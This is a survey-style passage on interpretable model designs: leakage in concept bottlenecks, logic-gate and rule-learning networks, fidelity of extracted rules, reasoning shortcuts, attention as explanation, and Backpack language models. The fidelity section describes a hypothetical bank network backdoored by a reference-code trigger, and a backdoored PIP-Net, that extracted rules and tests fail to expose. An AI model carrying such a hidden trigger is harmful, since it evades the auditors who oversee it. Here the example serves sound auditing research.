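Sequential training can leak information through the concept scores, even though the concept predictor is trained without the final task's labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on a set of handwritten digits that contained no 4s or 5s. The true concept labels were "no" for every image, so a label predictor using them could only guess, but with the model's concept scores it reached 69 per cent accuracy. A score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary around the 4s, and a 7 and a 0 lie at different distances.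 The scores therefore describe the general shape of the digit.

Their second experiment used three independent yes-or-no concepts, with the answer "yes" if at least two were true. They trained a joint model with labels for only two of the concepts. When those two disagree, the answer depends entirely on the third, which limits any predictor given only the two true labels to an AUC of 0.875. The model reached 0.999, so its two neurons also carried information about the third concept.

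### What the cures cost

The most direct way to reduce leakage is to round every concept score to 0 or 1, which removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.8. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, cites evidence that these rounded, or "hard", concepts leak less than continuous scores, though most designs still use continuous ones. Hard concepts can still leak, because even twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million cases. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits.

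A strict bottleneck also loses accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts for *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, and the independent model was 47.6 per cent accurate.

A side channel, or residual channel, adds unnamed neurons beside the concepts to restore the missing information. Koh and colleagues pointed out that a user who corrects "wing colour" cannot tell whether the side channel is also carrying wing colour. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a free neuron to their three-concept model, it did not reliably pick up the missing concept, and the named neurons still leaked. They also tried concept whitening, which removes correlations between concept scores, but could still predict each concept from neurons assigned to the others.

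Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. A correction swaps one vector for another, and training includes random corrections so that the label predictor learns to use them. These models stay accurate when the concept list is incomplete and respond well to corrections, but a vector can hold far more unnamed information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more each predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. In a single training run, a standard bottleneck scored 0.052, concept embeddings 0.098 and a probabilistic version 0.108. Another design, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score does not prove that the answer depends on the concepts.

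Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. In this view, leakage is benign if it supplies information missing from the list while the information about each named concept stays in the part that a user can overwrite. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that measures the error in the answer when every concept is set to its true value. With this term, a model with 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed neurons reached 73.3 per cent accuracy, and its concept scores were about as accurate as the strict model's.

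The two models also used the concepts similarly. Of the five neurons with the largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 were the same in both models, compared with 2.0 without the new term. This is good evidence that the named concepts kept their roles. But the 26-percentage-point gain over the strict model came from information that no concept label describes.

Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments shows that a successful correction is weak evidence that the original scores were accurate. An ordinary network, trained with the new term but never penalised for wrong concept scores, also became more accurate as its 22 chosen neurons were set to the true concept values. Before correction, those neurons matched the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the proper concept models.

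Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues replied in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that users rarely correct every concept, and that correcting only some can make the answer worse. Suppose a model grades a knee by adding a score for "bone spur" to the output of a side channel. The true grade is 2 and there is a spur, but the model scores the spur 0 and the side channel compensates by contributing 2, so the grade is right. If a radiologist corrects the spur score to 1, the grade becomes 3. In Guide Labs' terms, the correction fails the validity condition, because it creates a combination of spur score and side-channel output that the label predictor was not trained on.

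Verghese and colleagues proved that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions very nearly hold. They then tested bird models with 50 concepts each, trained with the proposed loss term, by correcting the concepts one at a time in random orders. In 91.2 per cent of the orders, the average loss at some point rose above its level before any correction. Adding a term that penalises any single correction that raises the loss cut this to 51.4 per cent and left accuracy at about 78 per cent. The increases were small. At the worst point in each order, the loss had risen by an average of 0.0054 without the added term and 0.0004 with it. These figures are averages over many photographs, so a correction could do more damage to an individual prediction.

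### Concepts without human labels

Concept labels are expensive, so many newer designs get them from other models. In the label-free concept bottleneck model of 2023, the language model GPT-3 lists attributes for each class name. A vision-language model, which represents pictures and phrases in the same space, then scores how well each attribute fits each training image. One linear layer learns to reproduce those scores from the backbone's hidden state, and a second uses them to predict the class. Automatic labelling made bottlenecks practical on the full ImageNet benchmark, where the label-free model reached 72.0 per cent accuracy and a similar design called LaBo reached 84.0 per cent.

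Using two linear layers in a row creates a new problem, because with enough concepts the model is equivalent to an ordinary linear classifier on the hidden state, whatever the concepts are called. Suppose the hidden state is two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the first layer computes *a* + *b*, labelled "furry", and *a* − *b*, labelled "striped". The second layer can get *a* back by adding the two scores and halving the result, and *b* by subtracting the second score from the first and halving the result, so it can use any linear combination of *a* and *b*.

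Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed this by replacing the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" and with words from a Wikipedia page on Roman law. On ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, linear models using either list still exceeded 85 per cent accuracy.

Their remedy is to insert a ReLU layer between the hidden state and the concepts. Replacing the concepts with random strings then lowers accuracy by about 25 percentage points, so the choice of concepts does affect the result. Accuracy still stays near 60 per cent, where guessing would give 1 per cent, which suggests that even meaningless concepts carry a lot of information about the image. The new model is also less accurate than an opaque linear classifier on the same backbone, which scored 91.3 per cent. It reached 82.3 per cent, or 85.5 per cent when trained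 to imitate that classifier. Tapli and colleagues warn that researchers still need to check the imitating model for leakage.

They also propose screening a concept list before training by checking whether each image scores highly on a few concepts or about equally on many. They calculate the entropy of the image's 100 highest scores, which reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 are equal. On ImageNet100, the entropy averaged 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for concepts from Roman law. On birds, the gap was much narrower, at 4.31 for attributes that people had chosen and 4.49 for Roman law, so the measure is a weak filter for specialised tasks.

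*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests leakage more directly. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about the image or the answer, and retrains the model. If the model is still accurate, it must be getting its information some other way. A second test replaces the model's own scores with values that reflect only the true labels, which should not make a model less accurate if it relies on the concepts alone. The label-free model leaked strongly in these tests. The study's own design, which models how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage.

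### Whether the detector matches the name

A concept can affect a model's final prediction without representing what its name describes. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to see which pixels affected the prediction of each bird concept. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg, even in independently trained models. The researchers caution that saliency maps may be unsuited to this task.

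The bird labels are a plausible explanation. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. A network can therefore get "black wing" right by recognising a crow from its beak, and the low concept error they report doesn't rule this out. Label-free models have a different weakness, because their target scores include the vision-language model's mistakes. Knab and colleagues report that there is still no standard test for either leakage or correct detection. They point to one recent step, a set of synthetic bird images that vary the attributes in a controlled way.

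*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* targets this failure by attaching pictures to the concept names. The model cuts an image into parts and matches each part to a learned prototype, which has a picture and a fixed list of concepts. A user can read the whole table of prototypes and concepts in advance and see, for example, which pictures count as "brown hair". The model recomputes each prototype's vector from its picture to stop the prototype from carrying hidden information, and it uses hard concepts to limit leakage.

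In one test, the designers trained the model on coloured digits with some deliberately wrong concept labels. Deleting the prototypes with wrong labels raised concept accuracy from 92.9 to 96.9 per cent, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8 to 97.8 per cent. On birds, the model's species accuracy was 63.4 per cent, against 63.6 for a standard bottleneck and 64.5 for an ordinary network. On face photographs, concept accuracy fell from 81.3 to 78.5 per cent. The bird version treats the whole photograph as a single part, so its pictures cannot show whether "black wing" refers to the wing. More prototypes improve accuracy but give the user more to check. An ordinary network still determines which prototype a part resembles, so ProtoPNet's problem with similarity can recur here.

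### What a leaky bottleneck can still show

When the label predictor is linear, a concept's exact contribution to the answer is its score multiplied by its weight, even if the score leaks, so a user can trace a mistake to a score that looks wrong or a weight that makes no sense. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that a partial explanation in terms that experts use is still useful, and that a strict model with the same incomplete list could offer no more. Mahinpei and colleagues treat leakage as a diagnostic. If continuous scores predict the answer much better than rounded ones, the concept list is probably incomplete, and experts can look for what is missing.

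If a bottleneck leaks, a factor missing from the concept list can still affect the prediction. A patient's age, for example, may affect the grade through the score for "bone spur", just as an applicant's age could affect the lender's "income" estimate.

Even without leakage, the backbone below the concept layer remains uninterpreted. The concept layer can show that a grade of severe arthritis was based on a bone spur, but not how the model detected the spur. Networks that apply correct logical rules to their concepts can also reach right answers from wrong concepts, and language models with a concept layer still have a large uninterpreted network beneath it. Knab and colleagues call the result "selective interpretability".

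## Logic-gate and rule-learning networks

A concept bottleneck usually combines its concepts in a weighted sum, so a small change in one score can alter the answer. In a logical rule, each condition is either true or false. "Stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" means the same thing for every image, and a person or a program can work out its consequences. Training depends on small changes that gradually lower the loss, so such rules are hard to train, because replacing an AND with an OR changes the output abruptly or not at all.

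### Training a logic gate

A logic gate takes two bits and returns one. The two input bits have four possible combinations, and a gate can return 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 different gates. They include AND, OR, XOR (which returns 1 if exactly one input is 1) and trivial ones such as a gate that copies its first input. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022), Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues built networks entirely from these gates. Their software connects each gate to two random outputs of the previous layer and keeps those connections fixed, so training only chooses which of the 16 functions each gate computes.

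To make this choice gradual, they replaced bits with numbers between 0 and 1 and treated them as probabilities of independent events, so *a* AND *b* becomes the product *ab*. During training, each gate computes all 16 functions and outputs their weighted average. Each function *i* has an adjustable number *wᵢ*, and its weight is exp(*wᵢ*) divided by the sum of exp(*wⱼ*) over all 16 functions. The weights are therefore positive and add up to 1.

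Suppose a gate receives *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2 and, for simplicity, gives weight to only three functions.

| Function | Formula | Value | Weight early in training | Weight late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | *ab* | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| OR | *a* + *b* − *ab* | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| XOR | *a* + *b* − 2*ab* | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Gate's output | | | 0.51 | 0.25 |

If a lower output would reduce the loss, training shifts weight to AND, the only one of the three whose value is below the average. After training, the software keeps only the function with the largest weight, so this gate becomes an ordinary AND that works on bits. For the inputs 1 and 0, this changes the output from 0.10 to 0. Fixing the gate early in training, when the mixture gave 0.50, would have changed its behaviour much more. Petersen and colleagues found that most gates settle on one function and that fixing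 them changed accuracy on handwritten digits by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Reading millions of gates

Logic-gate networks were designed for speed. After training, they have no weights to multiply, and a single processor core can classify more than a million handwritten digits per second. However, random connections work poorly on photographs, and the largest early network reached only 62.1 per cent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset.

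Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, arranged the gates in small trees and applied each tree at every position in the image. They started each gate with about 90 per cent of its weight on copying its first input, which helps preserve signals through many layers. Without this starting weight, one model's accuracy fell from 85.0 to 76.2 per cent.

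| Images | Gates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 147,000 | 98.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 1.27 million | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.08 million | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.0 million | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 28.9 million | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.0 million | 86.3% |

The last doubling in size added only 1.3 percentage points to accuracy. The most accurate alternative in the comparison, a network with binary weights, reached about 91 per cent but would need 87 billion gates.

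Researchers have since tried to explain why larger gate networks improve so little. Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, attribute this to the 16 adjustable numbers in each gate. Their version uses four per gate and needs 8.5 times fewer training steps, with stable accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. *LILogic Net* (2025) learns the connections as well as the gates.

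Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, found that widening a network mostly produces near-duplicate trees. They measured the difference between two trees by counting the input combinations on which matching gates disagree. As the width setting rose from 128 to 512 trees, the average difference fell from 3.05 to 1.86, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off. They then added a router, also made of gates, that picks a group of trees for each image. This raised the difference to between 4.6 and 4.9 and improved accuracy, but it also gives a reader another decision to trace.

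*On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that extra depth fails with random wiring because an early gate soon influences nearly every output, so training cannot give it a clear role. This also matters for readability. The paper instead has each gate combine the result of one gate in the previous layer with one bit of the original image. With this wiring, accuracy kept rising up to 150 layers on three image datasets. Each output bit comes from its own chain of gates, and a chain of 150 gates can depend on at most 151 input bits. A patient reader could follow one chain, but a class score counts the 1s from many of them.

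A gate in the first layer has a clear meaning, such as "this pixel is bright and that one is dark". Gates in later layers combine the results of earlier ones, and the CIFAR-10 networks in the table are 23 layers deep. In Guide Labs' terms, the gates satisfy nativeness and agreement perfectly, but they have no labels, so the interpretation condition cannot be tested. A processor is also made of exact gates, but its full wiring diagram would not show which program it was running.

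Exact gates are more useful to verification software than to a human reader. For example, software can try to prove that changing one bit of an image never changes the network's answer. Petersen and colleagues note that an earlier design allows efficient proofs of this kind. That design converts a trained image network into truth tables and then into gates, and it reached 70.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 189 million gates. But software can only prove precise statements, and nobody can write "the picture contains a cat" as a formula about pixels.

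### Learning rules about named things

Logic is easier to read when its inputs have names. Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette's differentiable inductive logic programming (2018) learns short programs about named relations. In one task, the user supplies the facts that 0 is zero and that each number has a successor, along with examples of numbers that are even and numbers that are not. The system learned these rules, in which an arrow means "if" and a comma means "and":

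even(X) ← zero(X)

even(X) ← even(Y), pred(Y, X)

pred(Y, X) ← succ(Y, Z), succ(Z, X)

The system had to learn the meaning of "pred", a helper relation. The learned rule makes it true when X is two more than Y. A number is therefore even if it is zero or two more than an even number. To show that 4 is even, the program starts from 0, derives that 2 is even, and then that 4 is. The rules hold for numbers far larger than any in the training examples.

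Before training, the system lists every rule that fits a template. It gives a weight to each pair of candidate rules, applies the weighted mixture to the facts several times, and raises the weights of pairs that lead to the right conclusions. The number of pairs grows quickly as rules get longer. With three variables and five relations that each link two things, a condition can take 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 forms. Two conditions can combine in 1,035 ways, giving about 1.07 million pairs of rules. Three conditions can combine in 16,215 ways, giving about 263 million pairs. The system discards some invalid or duplicate rules, but Evans and Grefenstette still had to limit rules to two conditions and relations to two arguments. On some tasks, most random starting points never led to a correct program.

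Zhuo Wang and colleagues' rule-based representation learner (2021) learns rules from tables of data without listing them in advance. Each AND node has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for every possible condition, and its output is the product of 1 − *w*(1 − *h*) over all conditions, where *h* is the condition's truth value. A condition with a weight of 0 contributes a factor of 1, so it doesn't affect the product, while one with a weight of 1 contributes *h*. OR nodes work similarly, and a final linear layer computes a weighted sum of the rules' outputs.

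Multiplying the values of a rule's conditions allows long rules, but the product of many numbers below 1 is so small that it leaves almost no gradient for training. A hundred conditions with a value of 0.9 each give 0.00003. Wang and colleagues changed the formula to keep the gradients large enough for training. They also calculated the loss with rounded weights, so that it measures the errors of the same true-or-false rules that the user will read. Their model was generally more accurate than other readable models on 13 datasets and comparable to large collections of decision trees. However, it can produce more rules than anyone will check, a problem it shares with additive models that have thousands of terms.

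### Fidelity and its three gaps

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which an explanation gives the same output as the network, whereas accuracy is the share on which an output is correct. If a network and a set of rules are both 90 per cent accurate on a yes-or-no question, their fidelity can range from 80 per cent, if they share no mistakes, to 100 per cent, if they make all the same ones.

In logic-gate networks, the soft model used in training can perform differently from the fixed gates that replace it. This gap was tiny for handwritten digits in 2022, but Rüttgers and colleagues list it among the obstacles to larger networks. An and colleagues removed it by computing each training output with the gates already fixed and using the soft version only to decide how to adjust the weights, so they trained and tested the same circuit.

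Rules extracted from an ordinary network usually match it less closely. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik's TREPAN (1996) builds a decision tree from a trained network's classifications of real and artificial examples. On four small problems, the trees gave the same classifications as the networks for roughly 86 to 96 per cent of new examples. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) similarly uses an ordinary network to train a logic network, which learns its own gates, connections and input thresholds. As with a formula fitted to a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, the new rules become the actual computation only if they replace the original network.

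Fidelity on test data can also differ greatly from fidelity on unusual inputs. Suppose a bank's network has learned to approve any transfer that carries a certain reference code. An analyst extracts rules that leave out the code and tests them on 10,000 transfers, including 200 suspicious ones that carry the code. The network approves all 200 and the rules refuse them all, yet the rules could still match the network on 98% of the test transfers.

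| Transfers | Number | Same output | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious, with the code | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| All others | 9,800 | 9,700 | 99% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,700 | 97% |

The rules are wrong about the behaviour an auditor would want to find. Methods that favour short rule lists make this error more likely, because a rule for 2 per cent of the cases lengthens the list and can raise fidelity by at most two percentage points. If the test data contain no transfers with the code, the measured fidelity rises to 99 per cent. The backdoored PIP-Net had the same weakness, since the images illustrating its prototypes did not contain the trigger.

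More testing reduces this risk slowly. If the rules and the network disagree on 0.3 per cent of inputs, a random test of 1,000 inputs will still find no disagreement about 5 per cent of the time. Over a million decisions, that rate means 3,000 disagreements. When both models are logic circuits, software can instead join their outputs with an XOR gate and search for an input that makes the gate return 1, which happens only when the two differ. If no such input exists, fidelity is 100 per cent on all possible inputs. The search can take impractically long for large circuits, and an ordinary network would first have to be converted into a circuit.

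### Right answers from wrong concepts

Even exact rules can mislead if their symbols do not refer to what their names suggest. This problem affects neurosymbolic predictors, in which a neural network extracts concepts from an image and fixed, human-written rules derive the answer from those concepts. The training data usually have labels for the final answers but not for the concepts.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with images of two bits and the rule that the answer is their XOR. If the network learns to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, it still gets the right answer, because flipping both bits doesn't change their XOR.

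| True bits | Right answer | Bits the network reads | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A network that computes XOR can get every answer right even if it has learned both input concepts backwards. Training cannot correct this, because replacing *a* with 1 − *a* and *b* with 1 − *b* leaves the soft XOR formula *a* + *b* − 2*ab* unchanged, so the flipped network has exactly the same loss as the intended one.

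*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. A concept learned through a shortcut can be free of leakage, meaning that it carries no unnamed information, and still represent the wrong thing. In Guide Labs' terms, the flipped network satisfies nativeness and agreement, since overwriting one of its bits changes the answer as the rule predicts, but it fails the interpretation condition.

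The 2023 study also gives a formula for counting shortcuts. With two yes-or-no concepts, a network can read each of the four true combinations as any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. The formula counts those that give the right answer for every combination in the training data. Under XOR, two combinations lead to each answer, so each true combination has two acceptable readings and 2⁴ = 16 mappings work. The table shows the counts for four rules, assuming that the training data include every combination. Each count includes the intended mapping, and the rest are shortcuts.

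| Rule | Mappings that work if the network sees both inputs at once | Mappings that work if the same network reads each input separately |
|---|---|---|
| *a* XOR *b* | 16 | 2 |
| *a* OR *b* | 27 | 1 |
| *a* + *b* | 4 | 1 |
| 2*a* + *b* | 1 | 1 |

The OR rule resembles "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Marconato and colleagues describe a car that confuses the two and still stops whenever it should. It would explain a stop for a pedestrian by reporting a red light. If engineers reused its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would not stop for pedestrians during one. Formal verification would not catch the mistake, because a proof that the car always stops when the variable "pedestrian" is true holds even if that variable detects red lights.

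### Remedies for reasoning shortcuts

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested three neurosymbolic methods. DeepProbLog calculates the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all concept combinations that imply it. Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks penalise a network for breaking the rules. With all three methods, every run that fitted the training answers almost perfectly on a three-bit XOR task had learned a shortcut. In a task that involved adding two handwritten digits, 83 to 100 per cent of such runs had learned one. Both training sets contained every possible combination, so more data would not have helped.

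Restricting the network to predicting each concept separately eliminated the shortcuts in both tasks. If the same network reads each bit, it must flip all of them or none. Flipping three bits changes their XOR, which rules out the shortcut, but flipping two bits leaves the XOR unchanged, so the shortcut still works. The restriction also requires inputs that can be separated cleanly, as two digits can but the objects in a street scene often cannot.

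When the training data left out some combinations, networks could still learn the wrong concepts. In a version of the addition task with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, they could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get the sums right. The researchers tried adding a loss term for reconstructing the image, an entropy term that encourages the network to use all concepts, and labels for some concepts. The table gives the F1 score for the concepts, which combines missed detections and false alarms into a number from 0 to 100.

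| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

With nothing added, the F1 scores for the sums were between 85 and 99, so a user who checked only the answers would have had little reason to suspect that the concepts were wrong. Training on a second task helped more. In a separate test, networks that learned both to add and to multiply digits had concept scores above 98, compared with about 0 for networks that learned only to add. For most real problems, however, it is not obvious what the second task should be.

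The results were worse on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 concepts. DeepProbLog's F1 score was 71.4 for the car's actions and 39.4 for the concepts. Concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues lists four remedies researchers have tried on this dataset, including concept labels, and none prevents all shortcuts.

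One way to reduce labelling is to give the network only a few labelled examples of each concept. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses these examples as prototypes and assigns concepts by similarity to them. This provably reduces the number of shortcuts if the concepts form separate clusters in the network's hidden space. That assumption may fail for street scenes, and it depends on how the backbone measures similarity, which was the weak point of ProtoPNet. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), Takemura and Inoue instead encode rules and constraints in one matrix. They conclude that how the rules are connected to the network strongly affects which shortcuts it learns.

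Background knowledge can also help if it resolves the right ambiguity. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, gave networks rules of thumb that make some concept combinations less likely without forbidding them. On digit sums, a standard method was 98.5 per cent accurate, but its concept F1 score was only 21. Their method raised the concept score to 50, compared with 99 for a network trained on full concept labels. Most of the gain came from a hint about the order of the two digits; without it, the score was 26. On a version of the driving data with six concepts, their method scored 36, compared with 31 for DeepProbLog and 46 for a network trained on full labels. All three were about 77 per cent accurate on the driving decision, so accuracy could not be used to tell which had learned the concepts best.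 A deliberately wrong rule of thumb could also push the network towards a shortcut.

Developers can look for shortcuts before training. A tool called countrss estimates how many shortcuts a task allows, and *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines whether the rules permit exactly one mapping. The paper traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as two concepts that could swap places without changing any answer.

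After training, developers can compare several networks that reach the same answers. If their concepts differ, the rules and data do not fully determine what the concepts mean. BEARS trains a group of concept extractors and penalises them for agreeing, so that the group gives lower confidence to ambiguous concepts. In Song and Hoehndorf's driving test, the average mismatch between confidence and correctness was 0.18 for a group of three, compared with 0.35 for DeepProbLog, although the group's concepts were no more accurate.

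Correcting the names of a network's learned concepts after training works for the flipped bits, where swapping the two labels fully fixes the problem, but renaming can't separate several real concepts that a network has merged into one.

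## Language models built from readable neurons, codes or word senses

A logic network needs a list of concepts in advance, which people can rarely write for ordinary text. The first popular claim that text models were readable didn't depend on such a list. It was about attention, a mechanism that gives each token a weight and passes on the weighted sum of the tokens' hidden states. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so software can shade each word of a film review by its weight. Many researchers took the darkest words to be the reasons for the model's answer.

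### Attention weights as explanations

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights explain the answers of networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. In the main setup, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces one hidden state per word, and a single attention layer combines the states. If the weights explain the answer, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should give a different answer.

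Jain and Wallace found that the words with the most attention were not consistently the ones that most affected the output, and that very different attention weights did not consistently change the output. They ranked the words by attention and by how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the altered ones highlighted "was", but the model's score for positive sentiment was 0.01 both times.

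This can happen because each hidden state also describes the surrounding words. Suppose the states at "waste" and "was" would each produce a logit of −4.6 alone, which is a probability of 0.01. Any weighted average of the two is also −4.6, so moving attention from one word to the other does not change the prediction. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement in a simpler network whose hidden states do not mix words, with a tau of about 0.65 on the same reviews.

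In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights because no trained model had produced them. Jain and Wallace had searched for these weights separately for each text, without retraining the network. Film reviews in the data average 179 tokens and the answer is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to copy the original's outputs while attending to different words. They succeeded, though the weights changed less than in Jain and Wallace's search.

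Wiegreffe and Pinter then passed each set of weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the network's F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter that the adversarial ones mostly lack. They also found that on two news datasets a model with fixed, equal weights did almost as well as one with learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so learned attention could explain little of the model's performance there.

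The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their adversarially trained models are a concern for anyone who wants a single faithful explanation of a decision, and they defend attention mainly as a plausible explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same adversarial training failed to produce different weights for question answering and sentence inference, so the problem may be worst in simple classification. Attention weights are part of the computation, but a reader cannot rely on them to predict how the output would change if the weights did.

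Later researchers redesigned the parts of the language model itself. Gao and colleagues note that most such designs have been tested only at small or moderate scale. Of the five designs below, one reached 50 billion parameters and the others had at most 1.3 billion.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers of Anthropic's language models. These layers normally apply the function to each neuron separately. The new function multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax, which is the exponential of that value divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the values in the layer. A large value in one neuron therefore shrinks the outputs of the others.

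In a layer of four neurons, a feature stored on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A feature of the same length spread over all four, (2, 2, 2, 2), becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The first keeps 95 per cent of its length and the second keeps 25 per cent, which favours giving each feature its own neuron during training.

By itself, the change made neurons seem much easier to read, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by adding layer normalisation, which rescales the layer's outputs to a standard size. The models then matched ordinary ones to within the equivalent of a 5 per cent difference in size, and training slowed by less than 1 per cent.

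Three of the researchers measured readability by reading the text snippets that most activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it readable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of readable neurons rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent. In the 64-layer model, which has 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent. Elhage and colleagues do not know why the gain was smaller. The larger model's neurons may represent subtler ideas that take longer to recognise, or the method may work less well in deep networks.

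The added normalisation is also a problem. When the softmax shrinks a whole pattern because it is spread over many neurons, the normalisation enlarges it again, so the next layer can still use it. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, weak activations were far more likely to have nothing to do with those words. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the model was passing on features that the readable neurons did not show, and warn that anyone who looked only at those neurons could wrongly conclude that they had seen every feature.

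They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the measure. A neuron's strongest activations can share a theme while its weaker ones do not, especially in a design that rewards strong, tidy activations. The percentages therefore show that architecture affects how neurons look, but they do not show what the neurons do.

More recent work casts doubt on the need for the change. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared feed-forward neurons with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained after the language model to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The paper found that the neurons were an equally sparse set of features, which fits the finding of Tigges and colleagues that ordinary neurons can often be described.

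### Backpack models

*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a model whose readable part is a dictionary of word senses. The model stores 16 sense vectors for each token in its vocabulary, and these stay the same in every sentence. To predict the next token, it multiplies each sense vector of all the tokens so far by a non-negative weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into logits. The senses take on different roles during training, without anyone assigning them. For example, one sense of "science" raises the logits of "fiction" and "denial", and another raises those of "replication" and "citation".

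Since the last step is a sum, changing a sense vector has the same kind of effect in every sentence. Suppose one sense of "nurse" favours "she" over "he" by 2 logits and has a weight of 0.5 in the current sentence. It then adds 1 logit to the difference, and halving the vector reduces this to 0.5. Hewitt and colleagues found that sense 10 of many job titles carried a gender stereotype. On simple prompts with one job title, the more likely pronoun was on average 4.3 times as probable as the other. Deleting sense 10 reduced this ratio to 2.9, and tuning the amount removed for each job reduced it to 2.2. A comparable edit to an ordinary transformer reduced its ratio only from 7.0 to 6.7.

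The largest Backpack has 170 million parameters and predicts text about as well as an ordinary transformer with 124 million, so the readable interface needs about 37 per cent more parameters. The Backpack was better at predicting the last word of a long passage (37.5 against 34.9 per cent) but worse on the BLiMP grammar test (76.3 against 81.9).

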